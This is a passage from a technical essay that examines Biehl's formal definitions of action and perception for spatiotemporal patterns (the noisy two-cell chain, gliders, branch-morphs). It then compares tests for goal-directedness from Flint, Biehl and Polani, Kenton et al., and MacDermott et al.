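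Biehl points out that a value action also need not affect anything outside the entity, since the probabilities for the rest of the system can be the same whichever value the entity takes. He says extent actions always have an effect because they change which variables belong to the entity. This is a very weak sense of "effect", because a different set of cells can belong to an entity without anything in the system changing.

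We can't rule out the static bit by requiring the two entities to be identical at time $t$. If they and their surroundings were identical, the whole system would be in the same state in both histories. In a deterministic system the next state would then be the same, so nothing could act unless we allowed several overlapping entities. In a system with noise, only chance could make the two futures differ. An action therefore has to come from either a hidden difference inside the entity or chance, and a bit that keeps its value is the simplest such difference.

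### Why noise looks like action

Truly random events are a problem for the definition because nobody can predict them. Biehl and Polani acknowledge that, by their reasoning, all random events should be actions. They don't want this result, but they rely on the entity set to prevent it. An action has to be part of an entity, and they expect that a good definition of entities will exclude patterns whose parts are independent of each other.

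Biehl also mentions a more direct solution, which is to require that an outside observer who could see everything, including the inside of the entity, could predict the action. *How Organisms Gained Causal Independence and How It Might Be Quantified* takes this approach. One of its five conditions for agency is that the entity's "will" comes from a non-random process inside it. But a strict ban on randomness could exclude too much. Biehl and Polani note that random number generators can be useful for reaching a goal. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who chooses at random can't be exploited.

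Requiring agents to be ι-entities prevents some random changes from counting as actions. In the noisy version of the two-cell chain, a cell's full history stops being an entity if the cell changes colour halfway through, so the change can't be one of that entity's actions. But Biehl found a case that this requirement doesn't exclude. Two ι-entities are identical at the first time step, and so are their surroundings. At the next step, one entity occupies only the bottom cell and the other only the top cell. This difference meets the conditions for an extent action, even though it can only be due to noise, since nothing distinguished the two histories at the first step.

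He considers four explanations:

- The definition of action is too weak, and should require an entity's present state to determine its next state to some degree. But if actions have to provide the connection from one moment to the next, it is unclear why we need a separate definition of entities.
- Complete local integration is too weak to connect all the parts of an entity. Biehl would find this surprising, since a pattern has to pass the test for every possible division.
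- The example is only unintuitive. Because ι takes all times and variables into account at once, it may connect the parts in some subtle way. Otherwise we have to accept randomness as a kind of "proto-action".
- Goal-directedness solves the problem later. The event remains an action, but the entity can't be an agent, because random behaviour doesn't fit together with its perceptions in pursuit of a goal.

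Biehl concludes that "none of these possibilities is unproblematic". The second possibility seems more likely than he suggests, because some patterns that switch between cells only barely qualify as entities in the noisy chain.

Another pair of ι-entities from the same chain shows that an action doesn't need noise in the history where it occurs. Let Z consist of cell 2 at time 0 and both cells at times 1 and 2, all black. Let Y be the same pattern without cell 2 at time 1. Z and Y are both present in the history where both cells stay black, but Y can also occur in a history where cell 2 turns white at time 1 and then black again. The surroundings at time 0 are the same in both histories, and Z and Y occupy different cells at time 1. Z therefore performs an extent action in a history where neither cell changes, even though Y, its supposed alternative, is also present in that history.

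Biehl noticed that his definition permits such cases. Requiring that the co-action entity not occur in the original history would stop Y from serving as Z's alternative, and so would forbidding entities with identical pasts to diverge within one history. Neither rule would help with the static bit, because a cell can't be both black and white in the same history.

### Stronger definitions

Biehl mentions several ways to strengthen the definition, but doesn't develop them. One is to require identical surroundings over several time steps before the action. This would exclude cases where an observer knew the difference but has just forgotten it. The sealed letter would still count as acting if nobody had ever read it.

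Another possibility is to require an action to make a difference to the environment. The cells in the constant chain would then no longer count as acting, since they never influence each other. But things that people don't regard as agents could still qualify. For instance, a hidden crack inside a boulder may determine whether the boulder breaks and dams a stream. The requirement also doesn't exclude noise, since a coin toss makes a difference to the environment if the environment copies it.

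We could add the requirement from Biehl's first explanation, that the entity's present state helps to determine its next one. Together, the two requirements would exclude the isolated bit and the coin toss, but not the boulder. They would also exclude a person's decision that nobody else ever learns about and that affects nothing else. Whether such a decision is an action is debatable, so excluding it may be acceptable.

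None of these versions identifies which part of an entity's next state is its own doing. Barandiaran and colleagues contrasted a person who dives off a cliff with one who falls. Suppose a person falls because the rock breaks. The definition rightly rules out a history with solid rock as the alternative, because the surroundings would differ. But the person could have been thinking of something else on the same breaking rock, which is enough for the definition to count the person as acting. Since the action is the whole next time-slice, it includes the fall. One could instead count only the features of the next state that differ between an entity and its co-actions. This would include the falling person's thoughts but exclude the fall, because everyone standing there would have fallen. The dive would still count, because a person in a different state of mind might have stayed on the cliff.

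## What can count as a perception?

The test for action keeps the surroundings fixed and checks whether another entity in the same place could have continued differently. A test for perception can instead keep the entity fixed and change its surroundings. Biehl counts any difference this makes to the entity as perception, because he defines perception as all effects of the environment on an agent. He doesn't distinguish perception from experience or sensory input, so calling these effects perception doesn't imply awareness.

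### Three environments, two perceptions

In the perception-action loop, two environment states are the same perception if they give the agent's next state the same probabilities. Suppose that a snail is out of its shell, and that its next state depends on its environment as follows:

| Environment | Out next | Inside next |
|---|---|---|
| Green leaf overhead | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Brown leaf overhead | 0.9 | 0.1 |
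| Beak touching the snail | 0.2 | 0.8 |

The two leaves have the same effect, so they form one perception, and the beak forms another. If all three rows were equal, they would form a single class, which Biehl interprets as no perception. If all three differed, the snail would distinguish every state of its environment.

What counts as a perception can depend on the snail's present state. Once the snail is inside its shell, a beak may not affect what it does next. The standard construction would still count the presence and absence of a beak as two perceptions, because it separates environments that have different effects in at least one state of the agent. For entities, Biehl compares environments only in the agent's actual state.

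What counts as a perception also depends on how many steps ahead we look. If the brown leaf is about to fall on the snail, it doesn't affect the next step but may affect the one after. Using the probabilities for two steps would then give three perceptions instead of two. Looking further ahead can split a perception but never merge two, because the probabilities for two steps determine those for the first. Biehl uses one step, which seems right here, since the leaf hasn't reached the snail yet.

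### From states to finished patterns

The construction needs several possible next states, but a finished pattern has only one next time-slice. As with action, Biehl's solution is to use other entities as the alternatives. To find the perceptions of an entity $x$ at time $t$, he goes through five steps:

1. Collect all entities that are identical to $x$ up to time $t$ and still exist at time $t+1$. These are the *co-perception entities*, and they include $x$ itself.
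2. List the surroundings at time $t$ that can occur together with at least one of these entities.
3. Put entities with the same next time-slice into one group, called a *branch*. The division into branches is the *branching partition*.
4. For each of the listed surroundings, calculate the probability of every branch. This probability distribution is the *branch-morph*.
5. Put surroundings with the same branch-morph into one class. These classes are the perceptions of $x$ at time $t$.

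If $u$ stands for the surroundings and $b$ for a branch, the branch-morph is

$$p(b\mid u,x_{\leq t})=\frac{\sum_{y\in b}\Pr(y_{>t}\mid u,x_{\leq t})}{\sum_{c}\sum_{y\in c}\Pr(y_{>t}\mid u,x_{\leq t})},$$

where $c$ runs over all branches. The division is necessary because sometimes none of the co-perception entities continues, and the probabilities in the numerator then add up to less than 1.

The entity's past determines which entities and surroundings are on the lists but doesn't otherwise affect the probabilities. This is because the surroundings and the entity's present time-slice together give the present state of the whole system, and the future of a Markov chain depends only on its present state.

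The second step admits surroundings at time $t$ only if they are compatible with some entity's entire future, which Biehl concedes seems strange from a causal point of view. He replies that in all other surroundings no entity with this past will exist at the next step, so there is no perceiver.

### What the division removes

The division has a side effect that conflicts with the aim of capturing all effects of the environment. Suppose that an animal can go left, go right or die:

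| Weather | Left | Right | Dies | Branch-morph (left, right) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| Storm | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.5, 0.5 |

The storm makes death four times as likely, but both kinds of weather have the same branch-morph, so they count as the same perception. The definition captures how surroundings affect a surviving entity's next step, but not how they affect its chances of surviving.

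One could defend this by saying that being killed isn't a way of perceiving something. In Lenia, for example, Biehl's definition would count it as a perception when an obstacle changes the shape of a pattern that survives, but not when the surroundings are certain to destroy the pattern. Excluding certain death is reasonable, but a higher risk of death still affects an entity that is alive now.

### Back to the loop and the glider

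In the perception-action loop, the five steps lead back to the snail's table. Each possible history of the agent's memory is one entity. The co-perception entities are all the histories that agree up to time $t$, and each possible value of $m_{t+1}$ gives one branch. To find the probability of a branch, we add up the probabilities of everything the memory could do after that:

$$\sum_{m_{t+2},\,m_{t+3},\dots}p(m_{t+1},m_{t+2},\dots\mid e_t,m_{\leq t})=p(m_{t+1}\mid e_t,m_{\leq t})=p(m_{t+1}\mid e_t,m_t).$$

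The last step works because earlier memory states give no further information about $m_{t+1}$ once we know the present memory and environment. Some value of $m_{t+1}$ always occurs, so the branches' probabilities add up to 1 and dividing by their sum changes nothing. Two environments therefore count as the same perception exactly when their rows in the table are equal. This recovers the standard construction for one present state of the agent, not the version that compares environments across all its states.

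Biehl and Polani also describe their definition as a formalization of Beer's classes of surroundings that a glider can survive, extended to systems with randomness. In a deterministic system like the Game of Life, each complete arrangement of the surroundings leads to one branch with probability 1, so the number of perceptions equals the number of possible next time-slices. A glider would have up to four perceptions in Beer's wedge shape and up to two in his rocket shape, although its past might rule some out.

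### When several futures can happen together

The branch-morph is a probability distribution only if no two of the possible futures can occur in the same history. This always holds in the loop, because the agent's memory can't have two values at once. For other entities, Biehl needs the weaker form of non-interpenetration, which says that entities with identical pasts can differ only if they occur in different histories.

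A problem arises when three entities, $x$, $y$ and $z$, have the same past, and $x$ can't occur with either $y$ or $z$, but $y$ and $z$ can occur together. We can't put all three into one distribution, because their probabilities might add up to more than 1. We can still compare $x$ with $y$, or $x$ with $z$, but nothing in the system determines which comparison to use.

The choice can change the perceptions, as in this example. Let $x$ mean that cell 1 is white at the next step, $y$ that cell 1 is black then, and $z$ that cells 1 and 2 are both black then. Cell 1 is equally likely to be white or black at that step. If a third cell, in the surroundings, is white now, cell 2 will always have the same colour as cell 1. If the third cell is black now, cell 2 will be black in only half the cases where cell 1 is black.

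| Third cell | $x$ | $y$ | $z$ | Comparing $x$ and $y$ | Comparing $x$ and $z$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| Black | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.67, 0.33 |

If we compare $x$ with $y$, the colour of the third cell makes no difference, so $x$ perceives nothing. If we compare $x$ with $z$, there are two perceptions, one for each colour.

Overlap also arises in more ordinary cases, because a pattern does not mark its own end. The pattern for a glider that lasts five steps does not specify any later cells, so it also occurs in histories where the glider lasts ten. The five-step and ten-step lives then violate even the weaker form of non-interpenetration, just as a constant cell's full history and its shorter ones do. Any entity set in which the same life can end at different times has this problem, unless its patterns include some later cells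 that show the life has ended.

### A perception in the noisy chain

Biehl's proposed entities, the ι-entities, overlap in both of his example systems. In the constant chain the overlap causes no problem, because each cell keeps its colour whatever the other does. Entities with the same past always have the same next time-slice, so there is only one branch and no perception, which is the right result for two cells that never influence each other.

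In the noisy chain, where the pair of cells keeps its state with probability 0.97, Biehl works through a case with three ι-entities. All three start with cell 2 black at time 0 and leave cell 1 unspecified at that moment:

| Entity | Time 1 | Time 2 |
|---|---|---|
| $x$ | Cell 1 white | Cell 1 white, cell 2 black |
| $y$ | Cell 1 black | Both cells black |
| $z$ | Both cells black | Both cells black |

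The surroundings at time 0 are therefore just cell 1, which can be white or black. If it is white, the future of $x$ has probability 0.941 and the future of $y$ has probability 0.0098. Dividing each by their sum gives about 98.97% and 1.03%. The other values follow in the same way:

| Cell 1 at time 0 | Comparing $x$ and $y$ | Comparing $x$ and $z$ |
|---|---|---|
| White | 98.97%, 1.03% | 98.98%, 1.02% |
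| Black | 1.03%, 98.97% | 1.03%, 98.97% |

The two rows differ whether we compare $x$ with $y$ or with $z$, so in both cases $x$ has two perceptions at time 0, "cell 1 is white" and "cell 1 is black". But the exact distribution depends on the comparison. Biehl attributes the agreement on the perceptions to the limits of the example. With only two possible surroundings, either the two have different effects or there is no perception, so a tiny change in the probabilities is unlikely to change the perceptions.

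The case is weak evidence that ι-entities perceive anything. All three patterns have an ι of only about 0.014 bits, so they barely qualify as entities. Also, $x$ occupies cell 2 at time 0 and cell 1 at time 1, and it supposedly perceives the colour of the cell it is about to occupy. That colour has an effect only because cells usually keep their colours. This is more like swallowing a red berry than seeing one. An animal that swallows the berry then contains something red, but it need not have noticed the colour.

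By comparing $x$ with a different entity, Biehl finds that $x$ also performs an action at the same step. So his definitions allow an entity to perceive and act at once, but they don't require the perception to be related to the action.

### Can perception be made unique?

As one remedy, Biehl suggests selecting fewer entities by keeping only the lowest-scoring division of each history. The parts of that division don't overlap, and he expects the resulting entity set to satisfy non-interpenetration.

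However, a pattern selected in one history can also occur in another. In one history of the noisy chain, every cell is white until cell 1 turns black at time 2. By Biehl's formula, the lowest-scoring division separates that black slot from the five white ones, so the five white slots form one entity. In the history where every cell stays white, the same rule selects all six slots as one entity, but the five-slot entity also occurs because its slots are white there too. The two entities have the same past up to time 1 and different time-slices at time 2. The remedy works only if we also stipulate that an entity exists only in the histories where it was selected, rather than wherever its values match.

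Biehl also raises the possibility that a similar definition could give unique perceptions even when entities overlap. One candidate leaves out the division, since sorting surroundings into classes doesn't require probabilities that add up to 1. Two surroundings would then be the same perception if they give every branch the same probability, where a branch occurs if at least one of its entities does. In the example with the third cell, comparing 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 with 0.5, 0.5, 0.25 would give two perceptions, without choosing between $y$ and $z$. The calm and the storm would also become different perceptions. The result for the loop would stay the same because the probabilities there already add up to 1.

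The disadvantage is that these lists are not probability distributions. Several measures for the loop, including those of autonomy and informational closure, depend on the probabilities of the agent's next state, and Biehl hopes to extend such measures to moving entities by replacing those probabilities with the branch-morph. The measures would need a distribution, but perceptions could be defined without one.

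### Does a warm stone perceive the sun?

A stone warms in sunlight and stays cooler under cloud. If the stone is an entity, and its temperature is part of the pattern, then sun and cloud lead to different probabilities for its next time-slice. Under Biehl's definition, sun and cloud are therefore two different perceptions for the stone. A wax candle that softens in the heat might have more perceptions than the stone. An entity perceives nothing only if its surroundings can't alter it, as with a cell in the constant chain.

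A definition of perception that a stone satisfies is acceptable if perception is only one of several conditions for being an agent, because the stone must also act and have goals. But the definition of action is weak too, and a stone with a hidden crack may satisfy it. The distinction between stones and snails would then depend almost entirely on goals.

We could require an entity to use what it perceives. Write $a_{t+1}$ for the action that belongs to the agent's next state, in the loop's sense of an effect on the environment, and $s$ and $s'$ for two perceptions. The agent uses the difference between them if, for some action,

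$$p(a_{t+1}\mid m_t,s)\neq p(a_{t+1}\mid m_t,s').$$

The snail passes this test if a beak makes it withdraw, because that changes what the bird can eat. A flight recorder does not pass it during the flight, because it stores the cabin's temperature without affecting anything outside itself. But the stone passes again, because it gives off more heat when it is warm than when it is cool.

The condition is also too strict in one respect. Someone may notice a star and do nothing about it, and we would still say that they perceived it. A better condition would require only that the difference could affect what the entity does in some state it might be in, or at some later time. This would include the stargazer, who might mention the star tomorrow, and the flight recorder once someone reads it. It still wouldn't exclude the stone.

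To deal with the swallowed berry, we could add a separate condition that counts effects only in variables the entity occupies at both time steps. A change then wouldn't count merely because the entity had taken in a new part. The pattern $x$ in the noisy chain would perceive nothing at time 0, because it has no variable in common between times 0 and 1. For a glider, the condition would ignore the cells the glider is just entering but keep most of the others. But the result would depend on how we name the variables, as degree-of-freedom traversal does, and the stone would still pass because it stays where it is.

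To exclude the stone, we need a reason why its response to the sun doesn't use information. Kolchinsky and Wolpert's scrambling test provides one. A foraging bacterium needs what it detects to match where the food is, but scrambling the sunlight that reaches a stone makes little difference to how long the stone lasts. On this stricter view, an influence is a perception only if the entity does better because its response matches its surroundings. But we then need a standard for "better", and if it isn't survival, it has to come from the entity's goals.

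## What would make an entity goal-directed?

Biehl's working definition of an agent requires goal-directedness, but Biehl's thesis defines only entities, actions and perceptions, not what it means to pursue a goal.

We can recognize a goal only from what one entity does over time, so we have to identify the entities first. If one ant carries a crumb halfway to the nest and another carries it the rest of the way, only the colony has delivered it.

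Several researchers have proposed tests for detecting goals from a system's dynamics or causal structure. They didn't design these tests for spatiotemporal patterns, so whether a test applies to such patterns depends largely on what it takes as given.

### Converging on a target

*The ground of optimization* (Flint, 2020) defines an *optimising system* as one that tends to move towards a small set of target configurations from anywhere in a larger set, the basin of attraction, and continues to do so despite disturbances along the way.

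One example is a program that computes the square root of 2. It starts with the estimate $x = 1$ and repeatedly replaces it with

$$x - 0.001\times 4x(x^2-2),$$

which moves the estimate downhill on the curve $(x^2-2)^2$. The first step gives 1.004, and the estimate eventually settles at about 1.41421. If someone overwrites it with 3 while the program is running, it returns to the same answer. Most programs would crash or give a wrong result after such a change.

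The basin excludes some starting numbers, although Flint says that any will work. From −1 the program finds the negative root, from 0 it stops immediately, and from 25 it overshoots further at every step. These exceptions are consistent with the definition, because Flint expects every basin to have an edge and says that a system "dies" when it crosses that edge.

A ball that rolls to the bottom of a valley also fits the definition. Flint accepts this and calls it a weak degree of optimisation. The ball still reaches the bottom if we move or push it, but not if we turn it into a cube. If we add a robot with the goal of getting the ball to the bottom, the system can cope with more disturbances, since the robot can lift the ball over a barrier. On this view, the ball and the robot differ in how many kinds of disturbance they can overcome.

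Flint's verdicts on some other systems are:

| System | Optimising? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Tree in fertile soil | yes | It grows to full size even after losing branches or its trunk |
| Moving billiard balls | no | If we move one ball, they come to rest somewhere else |
| Satellite in orbit | no | After a push, it stays in its new orbit |
| Water in a capped bottle | no | The water stays in, but any water outside doesn't return |

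The definition applies to a whole system, including both the thing that causes the change and the thing that changes. If a person is trying to make money, Flint counts the person and the economy together as an optimising system. The person couldn't earn anything without a liver, but Flint says that asking whether the liver is an optimiser generally has no answer, just as it makes no sense to ask whether the planet or the star is doing the orbiting. This is reasonable, but it means we can't use the test to find an agent within a larger system. We would need a separate definition of entities to pick out the tree from its patch of ground.

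The test also depends on how we describe the system. In the three-cell universe, where each cell copies its left-hand neighbour, two different states never lead to the same state, so nothing converges. The laws of classical mechanics are reversible in the same way. The ball in the valley comes to rest only because its motion turns into heat in the ground. The target set is small if we track only the ball's position, but not if we also track the heat.

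The Game of Life has the opposite problem. Many states of a finite grid lead to the same next state, so the range of possible states shrinks over time, regardless of what is on the grid. The grid as a whole would then count as optimising, at least weakly, for whatever it usually ends up containing.

An even easier way to find a target is to take any history and declare its exact outcome to be the goal. *Defining optimization* doesn't consider this a serious challenge, but expects a good definition to deal with it. Flint's robustness requirement rules this out for the billiard balls, because any disturbance changes where they come to rest, but not for a ball in a valley. *Defining optimization* calls cases like the ball in a valley "boring optimization", because people are usually interested in optimization that is surprising or impressive.

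### Goals as patterns in a record

We could also look for signs of a goal by watching a system without disturbing it. In *Apparent actions and apparent goal-directedness*, Biehl and Polani (2015) imagine a passive observer who receives a series of sensor values $s_1,\dots,s_T$ and has a memory state $m_t$ at each step. If the same observation and memory state occur twice but different observations follow, the observer suspects a hidden mechanism. Biehl and Polani call this an apparent action and measure the extent of such actions by the entropy $H(S'\mid S,M)$, the observer's average uncertainty about the next observation.

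Their measure of apparent goal-directedness is the number of bits that a compression program saves when it stores the record:

$$l(S)-Z(S),$$

where $l(S)$ is the length of the record and $Z(S)$ its length after compression. The idea is that pursuing a goal leaves some pattern in behaviour, and any pattern makes a record easier to compress. They require both apparent actions and apparent goal-directedness, and give three examples:

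| What the observer watches | Apparent actions | Apparent goal-directedness |
|---|---|---|
| A particle in random (Brownian) motion | yes | very low |
| A ball flying through the air | none, if the observer remembers its last position | high |
| A thief guessing the combination of a safe | yes | some |

The thief shows some goal-directedness by never trying the same combination twice. If the safe has 1,000 combinations, a full list of attempts takes about 8,529 bits without repeats, compared with 9,966 if repeats were possible. But after ten attempts the difference is less than a tenth of a bit. Biehl and Polani suggest using a common program such as gzip, but gzip compresses repeated strings, so it would probably not detect a pattern of never repeating anything.

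Some things without goals also meet the two conditions. The observer can't predict the next toss of a coin that lands heads nine times in ten, yet an ideal code can store the results in 0.47 bits per toss instead of 1. The coin therefore shows both apparent actions and apparent goal-directedness.

Biehl and Polani say they ignore both what causes these appearances and what makes an agent an individual. Their test therefore applies to a record, which could come from one thief or two taking turns.

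### Changing what actions do

A record of what a system did may not be enough to show that it had a goal. A rock can be exactly the right size to block a pipe, but it wouldn't have been a different size if the pipe had been wider. Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) use this example in *Discovering Agents* to explain their definition that an agent is a system that would change its policy (its rule for choosing actions) if its actions had different effects.

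They illustrate the definition with a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. The mouse chooses left or right, which gives the variable $D$. The floor is icy, so its final position $X$ matches its choice only 75% of the time. The cheese is in the right-hand square with probability 90% and otherwise in the left-hand one. The variable $U$ is 1 if the mouse gets the cheese and 0 if it doesn't. We can work out what the mouse should do when the conditions change:

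| Conditions | Chance of cheese if it chooses right | If it chooses left |
|---|---|---|
| As described | 70% | 30% |
| Cheese on the left 90% of the time | 30% | 70% |
| Mouse slips the wrong way 75% of the time | 30% | 70% |
| Mouse gets cheese half the time, wherever it ends up | 50% | 50% |

A mouse that wants cheese and has had time to learn should switch to the left in the second and third rows. In the last row it has no reason to prefer either direction, and changing how often it slips would make no difference.

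Kenton and colleagues represent such changes by adding a *mechanism variable* for each ordinary variable, which specifies how that variable depends on the others. The mechanism of $X$ is the chance of slipping, that of $U$ is the placement of the cheese, and that of $D$ is the mouse's policy. A change to a mechanism lasts for many trials, so the mouse can adapt to it. Pushing the mouse to the left once changes only $X$, and only in that trial.

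Their method then works as follows:

1. Take two variables, hold all the others fixed, and change one of the two. If the probabilities for the other change, draw an arrow to it. Repeat this for every pair, in both directions, including the mechanisms.
2. For each arrow from the mechanism of one variable $W$ to the mechanism of another variable $V$, check whether $V$'s mechanism still responds when nothing else depends on $W$. Then check whether the response stops when nothing else depends on $V$. If both are true, mark the arrow as *terminal*.
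3. Label $V$ a decision and $W$ a utility (something the agent cares about for its own sake) whenever a terminal arrow runs from $W$'s mechanism to $V$'s. Decisions and utilities that terminal arrows connect belong to the same agent.

In the mouse example, the first step draws arrows to the mouse's policy from both the placement of the cheese and the chance of slipping on the ice. Only the arrow from the cheese is terminal, because the policy stops depending on the chance of slipping once the mouse's position has no effect on whether it gets the cheese. The method therefore identifies cheese as the goal and position as a means to it. Neither Flint's test nor the compression test can make this distinction.

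Kenton and colleagues prove that the method finds the correct decisions, utilities and agents if a system satisfies five assumptions. One is that every agent chooses the best available policy after every change. The proof therefore covers ideal agents, and the method might miss a real mouse that was slow to learn. Another assumption excludes agents with a shared utility. If a human and a robot have the same goal, the method treats them as one agent. With a separate definition of entities, researchers could identify the human and the robot as two entities before looking for their goals.

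A thermostat alone doesn't count as an agent because it doesn't adapt when its actions have different effects. If the heater began to cool the room, the thermostat would still switch it on when the room was cold. Its designers would have made it differently if they had known about the change, so the thermostat and the process that created it count as an agent when taken together. Kenton and colleagues reach the same conclusion about reinforcement learning, where the training process adapts to changes but the finished policy generally doesn't.

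Bacteria, which Biehl counts as agents, are a difficult case for this definition. If the movements that normally carry a bacterium towards food began to carry it away, a single bacterium probably couldn't relearn how to swim, but a population might evolve to do so over many generations. The agent would then be the lineage, or the bacterium together with its evolutionary history, and the bacterium alone would be in the same position as the thermostat. Kenton and colleagues consider it an important insight that simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them. But someone certain that a bacterium is an agent could equally treat this result as a reason to reject the definition.

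The results also depend on which variables the researcher includes. If the model includes a thermometer's blueprint, the thermometer itself, and whether its readings are correct, the method labels the blueprint as a decision with correct readings as its goal. If the researcher leaves out the blueprint, the method labels the thermometer as the decision. Kenton and colleagues accept that the labels depend on the choice of variables, and offer advice on choosing variables but no procedure. The mouse's choice $D$ exists in every history, like the agent's memory in the perception-action loop, so the researcher has already picked out the candidate agent before applying the method.

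### How well does a goal predict behaviour?

In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) object that Kenton and colleagues never define what makes something a mechanism variable. One can describe the same situation with or without such variables, and Kenton and colleagues' method finds an agent only when they are included. MacDermott and colleagues use ordinary variables and replace the yes-or-no verdict with a score. They follow the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who holds that we are justified in ascribing a goal to something if doing so helps us predict its behavior.

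To measure how much a goal helps, they need to know what behaviour it predicts. They don't assume that anything with a goal pursues it perfectly. For each possible level of success, they take the policy that reaches that level and is otherwise as random as possible. If there is one decision $D$, which depends on circumstances $s$, these policies have the form

$$\pi_\beta(d\mid s)=\frac{e^{\beta\,\mathbb{E}[U\mid d,s]}}{\sum_{d'}e^{\beta\,\mathbb{E}[U\mid d',s]}}.$$

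$\mathbb{E}[U\mid d,s]$ is the average utility of choosing $d$ in circumstances $s$, and $\beta$ represents competence. At $\beta=0$ all choices are equally likely, and as $\beta$ grows the better choices become more likely. The *maximum entropy goal-directedness* of the actual policy $\pi$ is

$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi)=\max_\beta\;\mathbb{E}_\pi\!\left[\ln \pi_\beta(D\mid S)-\ln\tfrac{1}{n}\right],$$

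where $n$ is the number of options. The score measures how much better the goal predicts the behaviour than a random guess does. When there are several decisions, the measure adds up their scores and takes later consequences into account.

Suppose a mouse can now see whether the cheese is on the left or the right, and goes towards it 80% of the time. Give the cheese a utility of 1 and missing it a utility of −1. The best prediction has $\beta=\ln 2$, which also gives an 80% chance of going towards the cheese. The average logarithm of the predicted probability is −0.50, compared with −0.69 for a random guess, so the score is 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options, and one that moves at random scores 0. A mouse that avoids the cheese 80% of the time also scores 0.19, though MacDermott and colleagues note that one could give such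 cases a negative score.

If we don't know the goal, we can try many utility functions and keep the highest score. The result then depends on which functions we allow. A mouse that always goes right, wherever the cheese is, scores 0 for the goal of getting cheese but 0.69 for the goal of being on the right. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that any deterministic policy gets the maximum score if its actions can serve as its goal. They therefore measure goal-directedness towards a chosen set of variables, which can exclude the actions. A low score may only mean that the researcher chose the wrong variables.

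Suppose that only one of ten possible sizes would let the rock block the pipe, and the rock is always that size. If we treat its size as a decision and less water as its goal, it gets the maximum score of $\ln 10$, about 2.3. The measure uses the rock's actual size and doesn't account for what would happen if the pipe were wider. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that testing a system under changed conditions, as Kenton and colleagues do, might separate true goals from ones that fit by accident, but they leave this for later work.

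### Walking along a cliff

One test of the measure used a simulated agent in a grid of 4 by 10 squares. The agent starts in the top left corner and has to reach the top right, but the top row between them is a cliff. Wind pushes the agent one extra square towards the cliff 30% of the time. The agent gets 10 points in the goal square, loses 10 on the cliff and loses 1 anywhere else.

In one experiment, the agent followed the best policy except for a certain share of random moves. In another it always followed the best policy, but the goal region was between one and four squares long. MacDermott and colleagues scored each policy for the points it was actually trying to collect. They also used a small neural network to search for the utility function that gave the highest score:

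| Policy | Score for the actual points | Highest score found by the search |
|---|---|---|
| 10% random moves | 2.4 | 26.1 |
| 50% random moves | 0.20 | 2.9 |
| 90% random moves | 0.008 | 0.09 |
| Best policy, goal of one square | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| Best policy, goal of two squares | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| Best policy, goal of three squares | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| Best policy, goal of four squares | 18.9 | 35.4 |

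More random policies generally scored lower, as they should. Scores for the actual points also fell as the goal region grew from one square to three, because more policies succeed at an easier task, so success is weaker evidence that the agent was aiming for it. MacDermott and colleagues describe this as a steady decline, but the score rose slightly at four squares. The search gave similar scores for all four sizes. The agent always headed for the nearest part of the region, so a narrower goal predicted its path better than the real one.

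The gap in the first row, where one move in ten was random, is more troubling. The actual points, used as the utility function, scored only 2.4, while another utility function scored 26.1. This is probably because mistakes that lose more points are rarer under $\pi_\beta$, whereas a random move is as likely to take the agent off the cliff as anywhere else. So the goal that best predicts a system's behaviour can differ from the one its designers gave it, even in a very small world.

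The search is also unreliable. For a goal of one square, it found a score of 34.3, lower than the 37.8 for the actual points. MacDermott and colleagues say the search can get stuck and in general gives only a lower bound.

"Measuring Goal-Directedness" proves that if a decision affects a later variable only through an earlier one, the decision is at least as goal-directed towards the earlier variable. For example, something that pursues a goal for next week must be at least as goal-directed towards the state of the world tomorrow. We therefore don't have to look far into the future to find evidence of a goal, but we can't tell from a high score whether the earlier variable is an end or only a means.

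### Can a moving pattern have a score?

Like the method of Kenton and colleagues, the measure requires someone to choose a decision variable. This is a problem for entities that move or are absent from some histories, because no single variable represents them in every history. Biehl's definition of perception could supply a replacement. In it, an entity's branches are the different next time-slices of entities with the same past, and the branch-morph gives the probability of each branch for every state of the surroundings. We could treat the branches as options and the branch-morph as a policy. Neither Biehl nor MacDermott and colleagues propose this, but it would give an entity a score without a chosen decision variable.

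The combination would still have some of the problems of Biehl's approach. The branches could overlap, and an animal that took fatal risks would not be penalized for dying, because the branch-morph covers only entities that continue.

A criterion based on this formula would also need to limit the goals we may try. Suppose a stone is always warm after sunshine and cool after cloud, and each kind of weather occurs half the time. The stone scores 0 for the goal of being warm, because that goal can't explain why the stone is sometimes cool. It scores the maximum of 0.69 for the goal of matching its temperature to the weather. The second goal seems contrived, but the formula doesn't exclude it.

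Kenton and colleagues' test excludes the stone, because the stone would warm up in the sun whatever effects its warmth had. But if the test also excludes the bacterium, it doesn't make the distinction Biehl needs.

### Whose goal is it?

Scores like these measure how useful it is for an observer to ascribe a goal to a system. The normativity condition of Barandiaran and colleagues is stricter because it requires the norm to come from the system itself. The theory of autopoiesis suggests one source of such norms. If a network of processes has to keep producing its own components, some events help it continue and others threaten it, whether or not anyone is watching. For example, a bacterium needs food to continue existing, whereas a ball rolling into a valley continues to exist even if it gets stuck halfway down.

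Beer and colleagues derived a glider's limits from its own organisation, which shows that this kind of norm can be calculated in a small system. But a system can have conditions for survival without pursuing survival. A glider survives in some surroundings and not in others, and their results don't show that it steers towards the safer ones. Barandiaran and colleagues require a system to regulate its interactions according to the norm, so we would still need a test for regulation.

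Flint's account suggests a weaker sense in which a goal can belong to a system, which depends on whether a tiny physical change could give the system a different target. We could make the robot push the ball uphill by changing a few memory cells, but we would have to reshape the valley to change where the ball rolls on its own. A tree is an intermediate case, because giving it leaves of a different shape would mean changing the DNA in all its cells at once. The robot's goal is therefore a fact about its memory and doesn't depend on an observer. But the robot doesn't need the ball to be anywhere in particular to exist, so on an autopoietic account the goal would still belong to the robot's designers.

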